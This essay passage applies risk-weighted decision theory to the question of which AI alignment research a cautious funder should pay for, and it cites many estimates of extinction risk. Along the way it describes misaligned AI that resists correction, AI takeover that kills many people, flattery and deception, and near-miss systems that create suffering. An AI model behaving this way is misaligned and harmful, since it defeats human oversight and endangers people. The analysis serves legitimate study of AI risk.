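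Risk aversion gives the hard-world programme a small advantage, about 14%, beyond what expected utility already counts. Expected utility accounts for hard-world failure being worse, which is why the hard-world programme needs to move only half as much probability for an equal expected gain. The advantage doesn't grow much even if hard-world failure is far worse than −100. At the extreme, nearly all of the hard-world programme's benefit would get a weight of 1.8, compared with 1.4 for the mainstream programme, so with these probabilities the advantage can't exceed about 29%. Estimates of what speculative research will achieve are surely uncertain by much more than that.

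It's also unclear whether failure is worse in hard worlds. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* gives one reason to think so. At the easy levels, developers can usually patch a fault after they see it, while at the hardest levels they get only one chance, and a misaligned system could resist correction or do irreversible harm. But this mainly shows that fewer failures are recoverable in hard worlds, not that an unrecoverable failure is worse there than elsewhere.

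In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people alive would die in expectation, with a 25% chance of human extinction. Keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a weak motive to do so might prevent most of the deaths from industrial expansion. But such a motive would do little to prevent deaths in the takeover itself. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and very speculative.

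Greenblatt's considerations suggest that takeovers in hard worlds could be either more or less deadly. If training has failed more thoroughly there, the resulting AIs might lack even the faint motive. But he thinks less powerful AIs would be more likely to kill large numbers of people, because they would find it harder to take over without doing so. The hardest levels of Martin's scale involve systems that suddenly become superintelligent, and such systems might need to kill fewer people. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Greenblatt about the spread of outcomes. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back. Takeovers would then have two very different levels of badness, but we still wouldn't know which is more common in hard worlds.

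How much this matters depends on what the funder values. The difference between a takeover that spares most people alive today and one that kills everyone is enormous to a funder who cares mainly about those people, but much smaller to one who cares mainly about the long-run future. Greenblatt expects a takeover to leave humans disempowered and the future much less good even if humans don't go extinct, and Forethought counts a future in which AI conserves humans as people conserve pandas as an existential catastrophe. If hard-world failure is worth −10 instead of −100, the advantage of hard-world research falls to under 3%.

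The worst outcomes, perhaps futures worse than extinction, could instead come from partial successes in moderately difficult worlds. The extra weight would then favour whatever research prevents those outcomes.

### When mainstream research improves futures that are already good

Mainstream research may do more than prevent catastrophe. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced faults including flattery and deception, and an AI system without these faults would be more useful even in a world that would survive anyway. Some of the benefit of mainstream research may therefore come in good futures, where a risk-averse funder values it less.

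Suppose the possible outcomes are a catastrophe worth 0, a good future worth 80 and an excellent one worth 100, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. One programme prevents catastrophe, moving 0.0125 of probability from 0 to 80. The other improves good futures, moving 0.05 from 80 to 100. Again, each raises expected utility by 1. The status quo has an REU of 0.8² × 80 + 0.3² × 20 = 53, and the two programmes give:

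- **Preventing catastrophe:** 0.8125² × 80 + 0.3² × 20 = 54.61
- **Improving good futures:** 0.8² × 80 + 0.35² × 20 = 53.65

The programme that prevents catastrophe has a gain of 1.61 and the improvement programme has a gain of 0.65, a much wider gap than in the previous example. To match the larger gain, the improvement programme would have to move about 0.113 of probability instead of 0.05, which would make its expected gain more than twice that of the other programme.

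Any real mainstream programme would do something for survival. If half of its expected gain came from preventing catastrophe and half from improving good futures, its REU gain would be about 1.12. That is still well below the 1.61 for hard-world research, which could therefore have a substantial advantage.

However, extra weight on bad outcomes favours preventing catastrophe in any world. A mainstream programme that prevents disasters in the middle world, moving 0.0125 of probability from an outcome worth 0 to one worth 80, also gains 1.61. Hard-world research loses some of its value if part of its payoff arrives in good futures, as some of Sequent's might. A funder who wants to apply this condition therefore needs to work out how much of each programme's benefit comes from preventing catastrophe and how much from improving good futures, because the label "mainstream" isn't a reliable guide.

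The discount also depends on how likely the better future is. In the example, the excellent future has a probability of only 0.3, so each unit of improvement from 80 to 100 counts for about 0.6. If the excellent future already had a probability of 0.7 and the merely good one only 0.1, each unit would count for about 1.4. A cautious funder therefore places a high value on bringing a worse-than-usual future up to the usual standard, but much less on making an unusually good future likelier.

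### When the funder ranks worlds instead of outcomes

The funder can also reach the tempting argument's conclusion, even with only two outcomes, by treating each world's chance of survival as its value, ranking the worlds from worst to best, and applying r to the worlds.

In the earlier example with easy, middle and hard worlds, let survival now be worth 1 and catastrophe 0. The hard world ranks lowest and gets a weight of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, the middle world gets 0.8² − 0.5² = 0.39, and the easy world gets 0.5² = 0.25. Research that raises the overall chance of survival by one percentage point must raise it by 0.05 within the hard world, which is worth 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.018, or by about 0.033 within the middle world, which is worth 0.39 × 0.033 = 0.013. The hard-world research is therefore worth nearly 40% more.

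It's easy to do this by accident, for example by building a spreadsheet with a row for each level of difficulty, entering each row's expected value, and then applying the risk function to the rows. Rethink Priorities avoided the problem by making existential catastrophe one of the yes-or-no questions in its model, so each state of the world specifies whether the catastrophe happens.

Decision theorists would describe the funder's situation as a two-stage lottery. The first stage settles which world is actual, and the second settles whether it survives. Ordinary REU multiplies the probabilities through and uses only the final chances, a step called reduction. A funder who ranks worlds doesn't reduce. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) note in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* that people who don't reduce may not be indifferent between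 lotteries with the same probabilities of final outcomes. This is how the funder breaks the tie between research options that give the same overall chance of survival.

A funder who ranks worlds can choose research that leaves humanity less likely to survive. Suppose a mainstream programme adds 1 percentage point to the overall chance of survival by helping in the middle world, while a hard-world programme adds only 0.8 points. The funder values them at 0.013 and 0.0144, and so picks the hard-world programme. This funder would even accept a project that lowers the overall chance of survival, such as one that cuts the chance in the easy world from 0.95 to 0.93 and raises it in the hard world from 0.10 to 0.125. The funder counts a loss of 0.005 and a gain of 0.009, although P has dropped from 0.705 to 0.700. With only two outcomes, accepting that project violates stochastic dominance, which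 ordinary REU respects.

The result also depends on how finely the funder divides up the possibilities, and no fact about alignment determines the right division. Suppose half of the hard world's probability belongs to worlds where alignment is impossible, with no chance of survival, and half to worlds where it's hard but solvable, with a 0.2 chance. The research helps only in the solvable half, and one overall point is now worth 0.017 instead of 0.018. At either extreme, all the programmes tie. An overall point from any of them is worth 0.0142 if the funder keeps dividing until each world contains only one outcome, and 0.010 if the funder treats everything as a single world.

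The result reverses if the funder also applies r inside each world, valuing a world with survival chance p at p² and then weighting the worlds as before. The table gives the value of a one-point gain in overall survival chance under each method.

| Where the point is gained | Ordinary REU | r applied across worlds only | r applied within and across worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy world | 0.0142 | 0.0050 | 0.0096 |
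| Middle world | 0.0142 | 0.0130 | 0.0186 |
| Hard world | 0.0142 | 0.0180 | 0.0045 |

In the last column, hard-world research ranks lowest, at about a quarter of the value of research for the middle world, because squaring makes a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 very small. A two-stage evaluation favours hard-world research only if the funder is risk-averse about which world is actual and risk-neutral about what happens in it.

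*Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* (Bradley, 2015) offers a possible defence of that combination. It considers an urn with one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. A bet on red has a one-third chance of winning whatever the urn contains. A bet on black has a chance of two thirds, one third or zero, depending on the mix. If the three mixes are equally likely, both bets win a third of the time overall, yet many people would prefer red. Bradley explains this preference by proposing that chances have diminishing value, so going from no chance to one third is worth more than going from one third to two thirds. Someone who valued chances of survival this way would care most about raising them where they're low. For instance, if a chance p were worth √p, and the funder took ordinary expected values across worlds, a point gained in the hard world would be worth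 2.4 times as much as one gained in the middle world.

Bradley thinks this attitude is rational, but only towards objective chances, which are features of the world, like the mix of balls in an urn. He calls failing to combine two layers of one's own uncertainty "straightforwardly irrational". Much of the uncertainty about hard worlds seems to be our own uncertainty rather than objective chance. For example, Christiano's bet that explanations of neural networks are not much harder to find than the networks themselves is either right or wrong, and chance won't decide which. The defence might apply to the role of luck in politics or in the timing of discoveries, but it can't apply to all of a hard world's chance of survival.

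Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, also defend a concern for how chances are distributed among people. If only one of two people can have some good, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to one of them. This reason doesn't apply to worlds, because the hard world and the easy world contain largely the same people and only one of the two is real. Raising survival in the hard world therefore isn't a way of being fair to anybody. They also acknowledge that people with such attitudes can become averse to information and sensitive to when uncertainty resolves. The funder who ranks worlds is sensitive to this timing, and values the status quo at 0.547 if the difficulty of alignment becomes known first and survival is settled later, but at only 0.497 if both become known together.

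Giving up reduction might still seem worthwhile because keeping it causes problems too. Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, notes that reduction, continuity and an axiom called compound independence together lead to expected utility theory. Compound independence requires that replacing one branch of a two-stage lottery with something the person likes better always makes the whole lottery better. So anyone who departs from expected utility and keeps continuity has to give up either reduction or compound independence. *Revisiting independence and stochastic dominance for compound lotteries* shows that people who keep reduction respect stochastic dominance among compound lotteries if and only if they satisfy independence. Bradley and Stefánsson describe how people who keep reduction and look only to the future at each choice may settle on a plan and then want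 to abandon it, whatever they learn.

That is a real difficulty for REU when there are three or more outcomes, as in the examples with −100, 0 and 100 or with 0, 80 and 100, but not when the only outcomes are catastrophe and survival. With only those two, an REU funder ranks options by their overall chance of survival, as an expected utility funder does, so improving the chance of survival in any one world always makes the option better. A funder who drops reduction to break the two-outcome tie gives up survival probability to fix an inconsistency that ordinary REU doesn't have with two outcomes.

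## Does the answer change when catastrophe is already likely?

If catastrophe and survival are the only outcomes, risk aversion gives a funder no reason to prefer either of two alignment programmes that raise the survival probability P equally, whatever P is. But P matters a great deal to whether the funder should pay for alignment research at all. The money could instead relieve suffering now, which does some good even if a catastrophe follows ten years later.

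### Comparison with a sure benefit

Suppose a research project adds one percentage point to P, while another project adds exactly 1 unit of value to every possible future. If catastrophe is worth 0 and survival 100, both raise expected utility by 1. Like anything that adds the same amount to every outcome, the sure benefit also raises risk-weighted expected utility (REU) by exactly that amount. With r(p) = p², the research gains more or less than that depending on P:

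| P without the research | P with the research | REU gain from the research | REU gain from the sure benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

The two projects are equally valuable when P is just under 0.5. Risk aversion raises the value of the research above its expected value when P is higher than that, and lowers it when P is below.

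At P = 0.9, catastrophe is an unusually bad outcome, and the funder gives it a weight of 0.19, almost twice its probability of 0.1. At P = 0.1, catastrophe is the normal outcome, and its weight of 0.99 can't be much higher than its probability of 0.9. Survival is the unusually good outcome and has a weight of only 0.01. The gains of 1.81 and 0.21 are the same as those of the insurance and the lottery ticket in Buchak's example, so for a pessimist, research that might prevent a catastrophe is like the lottery ticket.

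Pessimists are often the people most drawn to hard-world research, because someone who is nearly sure that mainstream methods will fail sees little point in improving them. But the same belief makes P low, and a low P reduces the value of every alignment project under REU. Cutting takeover risk from 20% to 19.6%, as Christiano thinks the Alignment Research Center might, was worth about 0.64 units, while a cut from 90% to 89.6% would be worth about 0.08.

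A large enough improvement in the probability of survival avoids the penalty. When the rule squares probabilities, raising survival from P to P′ gains 100 × (P′² − P²), which is the expected gain multiplied by P + P′. The rule therefore values a project above its expected gain whenever P + P′ is more than 1. Raising survival from 0.3 to 0.8, for example, gains 55 units, compared with 50 in expectation. But a project with a 2% chance of achieving this raises the overall probability only from 0.30 to 0.31, which gains 0.61 units, compared with 1 in expectation.

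### Benefits that depend on survival

In Buchak's comparison, every risk-averse funder prefers the insurance to the steady programme, however likely the bad event is, because her steady programme adds nothing if that event occurs.

The two-outcome model gives the same result if the steady benefit arrives only when humanity survives. The benefit must then be 1/P units to be worth 1 unit in expectation. With r(p) = p², it adds P² × 1/P = P, while research that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point adds about 2P. The research is worth about twice as much as the steady benefit at every P, although at P = 0.1 both values are small (about 0.2 and 0.1). With r(p) = pᵏ, the research is worth about k times as much.

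The comparison therefore depends on when the alternative's benefits arrive. Pain relief for people who are ill this year would help them before almost any AI catastrophe. When a malaria net saves a child's life, much of the benefit comes over the following decades, and a catastrophe could cut that short.

Suppose a share s of a programme's expected benefit arrives whatever happens, and the rest arrives only if humanity survives. Under the squared weighting, alignment research with the same expected value ranks above the programme if the probability of survival, P, is above s/(1 + s). This threshold is 1/2 if all of the programme's benefit is sure, 1/3 if half of it is, and 1/6 if a fifth of it is. If P = 0.4 and all three options have the same expected value, a funder would rank pain relief, whose benefit is sure, first, alignment research second, and a programme with half of its benefit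 at risk third.

### Research that does more good in a worse world

These comparisons hold the expected gain fixed and vary P, but a pessimist may also expect the research to achieve more, since there are more catastrophes to prevent. If a project would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, it raises P by 0.01 × (1 − P).

| P | Gain in expected utility | Gain in REU, r(p) = p² |
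|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

An expected utility funder values this project nine times as much at P = 0.1 as at P = 0.9. A risk-averse funder values it about equally at both, and much more at P = 0.5. If the alternative were a sure benefit of 0.3 units, the expected utility funder would choose the research at P = 0.1 and P = 0.5, while the risk-averse funder would choose it only at P = 0.5.

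The greater need for hard-world research may outweigh the penalty, so a pessimist can still have good reason to fund it. The penalty only means that risk aversion isn't part of that reason.

### The same reversal with concave utility

The reversal isn't unique to REU. A funder can also be cautious by using ordinary expected utility but counting each extra unit of good for less than the one before, for instance by taking a world's utility to be the square root of its total value.

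Suppose total value is 100 after a catastrophe and 400 if we survive, and utility is the square root of total value, so the utilities are 10 and 20. Research that raises P, the probability of survival, by one percentage point raises expected total value by 3 and expected utility by 0.1, whatever P is. The alternative, a benefit of 3 in every future, raises utility by 0.149 if there is a catastrophe (from √100 to √103) but by only 0.075 if there isn't (from √400 to √403).

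| P | Utility gain from the research | Utility gain from the sure benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

For small projects, the break-even point is P = 2/3, where P is the probability of survival. The slope of the square root is 1/20 at a value of 100 (catastrophe) and 1/40 at a value of 400 (survival). Research that moves a small probability e from catastrophe to survival raises the expected square root by 10e. A sure benefit with the same expected value, 300e, raises it by 300e × (P/40 + (1 − P)/20), which simplifies to 7.5e × (2 − P). This is less than 10e, making the research better, when P is above 2/3.

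Under REU, the research loses value as P falls, while the value of the sure benefit stays fixed. Here, the sure benefit gains value instead, because more of it arrives in a poor world, where each unit counts double, and the value of the research doesn't change. The penalty is also milder in this example. At P = 0.1, the research is worth about 70% as much as the sure benefit, compared with 21% under REU with the square.

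The threshold rises as the catastrophe gets worse. If L is the total value after a catastrophe and H is the value after survival, the threshold is √H/(√L + √H). A catastrophe that left a value of only 4 would put it at about 0.91. Preventing this worse catastrophe is worth more, since each percentage point of survival probability now adds 0.18 in utility instead of 0.1. But the utility of the sure benefit rises even more, because the square root makes every unit very valuable in a world that has almost nothing left.

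As before, these results hold only if the benefit arrives even in a catastrophe. If it arrived only in futures without one, it would add 7.5e with the original numbers, compared with 10e for the research, and the research would be worth more at every P.

### Why more risk aversion can lower the value of insurance

When P is high, increasing risk aversion strengthens the case for preventing catastrophe only up to a point. With r(p) = pᵏ, a very small increase in P is worth k × Pᵏ⁻¹ times its expected value. At P = 0.9, this factor is 1.8 for k = 2 and peaks at about 3.9 near k = 10. By k = 50 it has fallen to 0.29, so the funder would prefer a sure benefit about a third as large as the expected value.

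The factor falls because a funder with exponent k values the world at the average of the worst result in k independent draws. With 50 draws and a survival probability of P = 0.9, the chance that every draw is a survival is about 0.5%. The worst draw is therefore almost certain to be a catastrophe, and making each draw slightly safer hardly changes that. A sure benefit still improves the worst result, whatever it is.

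The threshold moves up accordingly. The gain factor is above 1 only if P is higher than k^(−1/(k − 1)):

| Exponent k | Research gets a bonus if P is above |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.92 |

As k approaches 1, the threshold approaches about 0.37. So among funders with a risk function of this form, anyone who thinks survival is less likely than 37% gives small alignment projects a penalty, however mild their risk aversion. (If it's very mild, the penalty is tiny too.)

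Under conditional value-at-risk, the answer changes abruptly. Suppose the funder considers only the worst tenth of cases. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9% is then worth ten times its expected value, but cutting it from 15% to 14% is worth nothing, because the worst tenth consists entirely of catastrophes both before and after.

Maximin, the limiting case of risk aversion, gives zero value to research that leaves any chance of catastrophe. It would value a project that removed the danger completely at 100 units, but no real research project is certain to do that. A maximin funder would therefore pay for the smallest sure benefit rather than reduce the risk of catastrophe from 90% to 1%.

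### Is a bad background a reason to take long shots?

Hayley Clatterbuck, writing for Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team, argues that people should be less risk-averse when the world is likely to be pretty bad without their action. Her example is someone who must pay a bookie $1,000 by tomorrow to save their kneecaps. If they have $950, they should take safe bets that would probably bring in the last $50, but if they have only $100, they should probably take a long shot at a jackpot.

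REU produces some of this behaviour without any change in r. Clatterbuck links her point to Allais cases, choice problems in which people typically pay a lot to turn a near-certain win into a certain one, but care much less about an equal increase in their chances when they'll probably lose anyway. With r(p) = p², raising P from 0.99 to 1 is worth 1.99 units and raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 is worth 0.21, so the funder pays less for the same increase in safety when catastrophe is already likely.

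The debtor, however, takes the long shot, while the REU funder at P = 0.1 prefers the sure benefit to the research. They differ because a sure $50 is useless to someone who has $100 and needs $1,000, whereas a funder who cares about present suffering values relieving it even if the world ends later. A funder who cares only about whether humanity survives is in the debtor's position. A sure benefit that doesn't affect survival is worth nothing to them, so they should fund whatever raises P most, however low P is.

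The remark could also mean that a funder should adopt a flatter r when P is low. That would shrink the penalty and bring the funder's valuation of the research closer to its expected value. But it wouldn't give pessimists a bonus, and a funder who changed r based on the odds would no longer be following REU, which applies the same r to every gamble.

### What people currently estimate

Most published estimates put P above one half, though some well-known pessimists put it far below. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites their median as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. The audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the question, and their median was in the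 40–60% range. But they had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and their question asked about AI development that continues unimpeded.

Estimates from people who work on the problem fall in between. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the 2023 question. The median answer was 10%, and nine tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers vary much less than the experts' do, but that is weak evidence that they're right, since the models were presumably trained on much of the same text.

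In November 2026, Paul Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), which reports the remark, gives no percentage. A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

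In September 2026, Hubinger said he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said this during a surge of public attention that, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), followed the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over the risk of extinction. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also estimated the chance of extinction to be at least 10%.

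Others are much more pessimistic. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% for extinction, with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, at over 80% and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 95%.

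The next table treats each figure as the funder's total probability of catastrophe, and treats an estimate of "more than 10%" as 10%. The last three columns give the gain factor for a small alignment project, where a factor below 1 is a penalty.

| Estimate | P | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023, median (5%) | 0.95 | 1.46 | 1.90 | 6.30 |
| Hubinger, Nanda (10%) | 0.90 | 1.42 | 1.80 | 3.87 |
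| AI safety and existential risk leaders, median (25%) | 0.75 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Irving (50%) | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Williams (70%) | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Yudkowsky (95%) | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With the square, the estimates of the 2023 researchers, the 2026 leaders, Hubinger and Nanda, along with Christiano's one-year figure, all fall where risk aversion favours preventing catastrophe. The estimates of Irving and the Harvard audience are about at the threshold, and those of Williams, Hendrycks and Yudkowsky are on the other side, where risk aversion counts against prevention. For a much more risk-averse funder, with k = 10, this penalty starts once the risk of catastrophe exceeds about 23%. The 2026 leaders' median estimate is above that.

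Several of these figures probably overstate P, because they cover only part of the danger. Christiano's 10% is for one year. If the risk stayed at 10% a year, P would fall below one half in the seventh year, though he didn't say it would stay there. Extinction is also a narrower outcome than catastrophe. In a 2022 forecasting exercise, AI experts' median probabilities by 2100 were 3% for extinction caused by AI and 12% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano as fearing a takeover in which AI systems "call the shots" and people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover could happen without extinction.

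Some catastrophes would not involve misalignment. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, participants picked the three AI risks that worried them most for 2025–2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%). These dangers lower P even if alignment research can do little about them, so they reduce the bonus for preventing misalignment.

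Conditional estimates need the opposite correction. Williams's 70% is conditional on no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so anyone who thinks either is likely should use a lower risk. Similarly, according to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Christiano's overall P could still be one half or more, because superintelligence might not arrive soon and developers might find a better approach before it does.

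Shendruk objects to estimating these probabilities at all. She calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign", since nobody has measured anything and there is no record of past cases to calibrate against. The estimates do fall on both sides of every threshold in the table, so a funder can't choose between them just by citing an expert. But REU requires only the funder's own probability, and with a squared risk function the main question is whether that probability is above or below one half.

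A funder who can't choose between two experts should average their probabilities before applying r. If the funder is equally confident in a 5% risk and a 95% risk, P is 0.5 and the gain factor at k = 10 is 0.02, which is a large penalty. Averaging the two experts' gain factors instead would give about 3.15, a large bonus, and would repeat the mistake of ranking worlds instead of outcomes.

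## What if some futures are worse than extinction?

The estimates of P count every future without a catastrophe as a success. But survival doesn't always lead to utopia, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) pointed out. People could survive into a future so full of suffering that extinction would have been better. That future would then rank last, so a risk-weighted rule would give it the extra weight, and research that prevents extinction might no longer count as insurance.

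### Pettigrew's four futures

Pettigrew built a model in which this problem is so severe that a cautious donor should prefer extinction. One unit of value is a year of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure, and there are four possible futures:

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy (10 billion people at a time, for a billion years) | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre (long but middling, or happy but shorter) | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 |
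| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable (as many people for as long, in unremitting pain) | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount, by working towards a peaceful and painless end. Neither charity changes the relative odds of the other three futures (happy, mediocre and miserable), so the Happy Future Fund makes all three more likely by the same proportion.

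Expected utility clearly favours the Happy Future Fund. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so the donation raises its probability by a hundred times as much, and adds about a billion units of expected utility overall. By comparison, saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life.

With r(p) = pᵏ and k above 1.5, the order reverses. The Quiet End Foundation comes first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. With these numbers, the switch already happens at a k of about 1.41. The next table breaks down the effect of a donation to the Happy Future Fund, in millions of units.

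| Effect of the donation | Expected utility | REU, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The happy future becomes more likely | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Extinction gives way to at least a mediocre future | +1 | +1.5 |
| The miserable future becomes more likely | −10 | −15.2 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 |

Risk aversion multiplies the loss from the miserable future by one and a half and divides the gain from the happy future by about 210. The reversal therefore happens mostly because this donor gives so little weight to a 1-in-100,000 chance of a wonderful future, and only slightly because they give more weight to the miserable one.

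This makes the result sensitive to how likely the happy future is. If we ignore the small contribution of the mediocre future, the Happy Future Fund loses whenever pᵏ⁻¹ is below 1/100, where p is the probability of the happy future and 1/100 is the ratio of the miserable future's probability to p. That means p below 1 in 10,000 for k = 1.5, and below 1 in 100 for k = 2. So a donor who squares probabilities (k = 2) and gives the happy future a 5% chance and the miserable one a 0.05% chance should still try to prevent extinction.

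Pettigrew tested other changes and found that, at k = 1.5, the reversal holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, and even if the donation's effect is much larger or smaller. Counting animals or digital minds doesn't remove it, because they could be miserable too. Tripling the value of the happy future, perhaps because of its art and science, restores the usual order at k = 1.5, but even multiplying it by eight isn't enough at k = 1.6.

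The reversal is more fragile if both charities also improve whatever future there is. In one variation, their work makes the mediocre future n times as likely, and the happy future 2n times as likely, relative to the miserable one. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund then wins at a low n. At k = 1.7 it wins only once n reaches nearly 5, and at k = 2 it still loses at n = 9.

Pettigrew presents this argument as a challenge to longtermism, the view that securing a long and good future should be the world's top priority, and not as advice to hasten extinction. He doesn't know whether the mistake is in the ethical assumptions or somewhere else, and he hopes the argument will make people think harder about risk.

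### Making misery less likely directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) point out in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that even a donor who cares above all about avoiding the miserable future has better options than extinction. The donor could work against things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. If a project reduces the probability of a miserable future by a given amount, shifting that probability to a mediocre or happy future is better than shifting it to extinction, whatever the donor's attitude to risk.

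Pettigrew's own numbers support this reply. The Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of misery by only about one in a trillion, and to do that it has to raise the probability of extinction by ten million times as much. At k = 1.5, it gains about 9 million units. A project that lowered the probability of misery by the same amount without making the happy future less likely would gain about 15 million. The direct project might still be harder to carry out. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that threats like totalitarianism are hard to eliminate for good because they can come back.

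But they also doubt that anyone could bring about a quiet end. Most people won't voluntarily stop having children, so the realistic routes to extinction are things like great-power war or a rush to advanced AI, which would also make a miserable future more likely. For instance, an AI system might disempower humanity without killing everyone. This reply seems to me the most important one for alignment, since neglecting alignment research is very different from donating to the Quiet End Foundation.

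Pettigrew also argues that morality requires everyone to be risk-averse, partly because most people affected by such choices are. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that our choices change which people will exist, and so which attitudes to risk they will have. Suppose a woman can either have a child now, who has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or have a different child later, who is certain to have a merely satisfied life. The first child would grow up risk-averse and the second risk-seeking. Judged by the attitude of the child she has, either choice is wrong, because the first child's attitude favours the safe option and the second child's favours the gamble. This objection doesn't affect donors who are risk-averse themselves.

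Another common reason to prevent extinction is that survivors could deal with the remaining dangers later. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that this reason can fail under REU. In their example, civilisations on two planets will both become either utopias (probability 0.7) or dystopias (probability 0.3). A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble on both planets is worth −4, so the funder would prefer both planets to be extinct.

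People on one planet can end their civilisation now, or they can wait, with a 50% chance of developing the technology to stop the gamble on the other planet too. Under REU, ending it now is worth −2, with the other planet's gamble left in place. Waiting is worth −15.5, even though it might prevent a gamble that the funder finds unacceptable. This is because waiting halves the chance of a utopia on the other planet, from 0.7 to 0.35, which cuts the utopia's weight from 0.49 to 0.12, while the dystopia's weight falls only from 0.51 to 0.28. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a strong reason to reject REU, but it's an odd result for a rule meant to express caution.

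### Near misses

Alignment research could make a miserable future more likely by producing a near miss, a partial alignment success that avoids extinction but leads to a very bad future. According to Reducing Suffering, a website of essays on preventing suffering, an AI that cares only about making paperclips has little reason to create minds like ours, but one that almost shares human values might create vast numbers of them and get something important wrong. For example, if people told it to fill the universe with happy minds, it might misunderstand happiness and create minds with severe depression or anxiety.

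A more extreme example on the site is a system whose goal represents human values perfectly, except that an error has flipped its sign, so it would bring about whatever people most want to avoid. The essay describes this as a toy example that is hopefully unrealistic.

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for any AI outcome worse than one in which the AI quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips. An AI system that has a full model of what people value also has a model of what they would most hate. A small error could make the system pursue that outcome, and an extortionist could threaten the system with it. Yudkowsky therefore advises developers not to teach early advanced systems all of human values, and instead to build systems that do limited tasks and avoid side effects their operators haven't approved. People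 who label training examples could also mark death and fates worse than death the same way, which would make the system less likely to learn the difference.

Developers have largely done the opposite. They train language models on human writing, which contains plenty about what people dread, and then on written principles and human ratings. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes its work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour often takes on a generally malicious persona. This is far from astronomical suffering, but it is some evidence that a narrow change in training can turn a model's behaviour from good to bad.

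More alignment research could make near misses more or less likely. Reducing Suffering suggests that the risk first rises and then falls as research progresses. With no alignment research, nobody points AI systems towards human values, so they can't narrowly miss them, and with perfect research they don't miss at all. An extra project therefore raises or lowers the risk depending on whether we have passed the peak.

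A badly misaligned system could also cause enormous suffering. It might simulate minds in agony because the simulations are useful to it, whereas a nearly aligned system might at least have learned to avoid the worst kinds of pain. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* drew a similar exchange in its comments. One commenter argued that the worst failures wouldn't arise if nobody tried to align AI. The reply was that completely misaligned systems might also get into destructive conflicts with other AIs, and that since some alignment work is already under way, more of it might reduce near misses.

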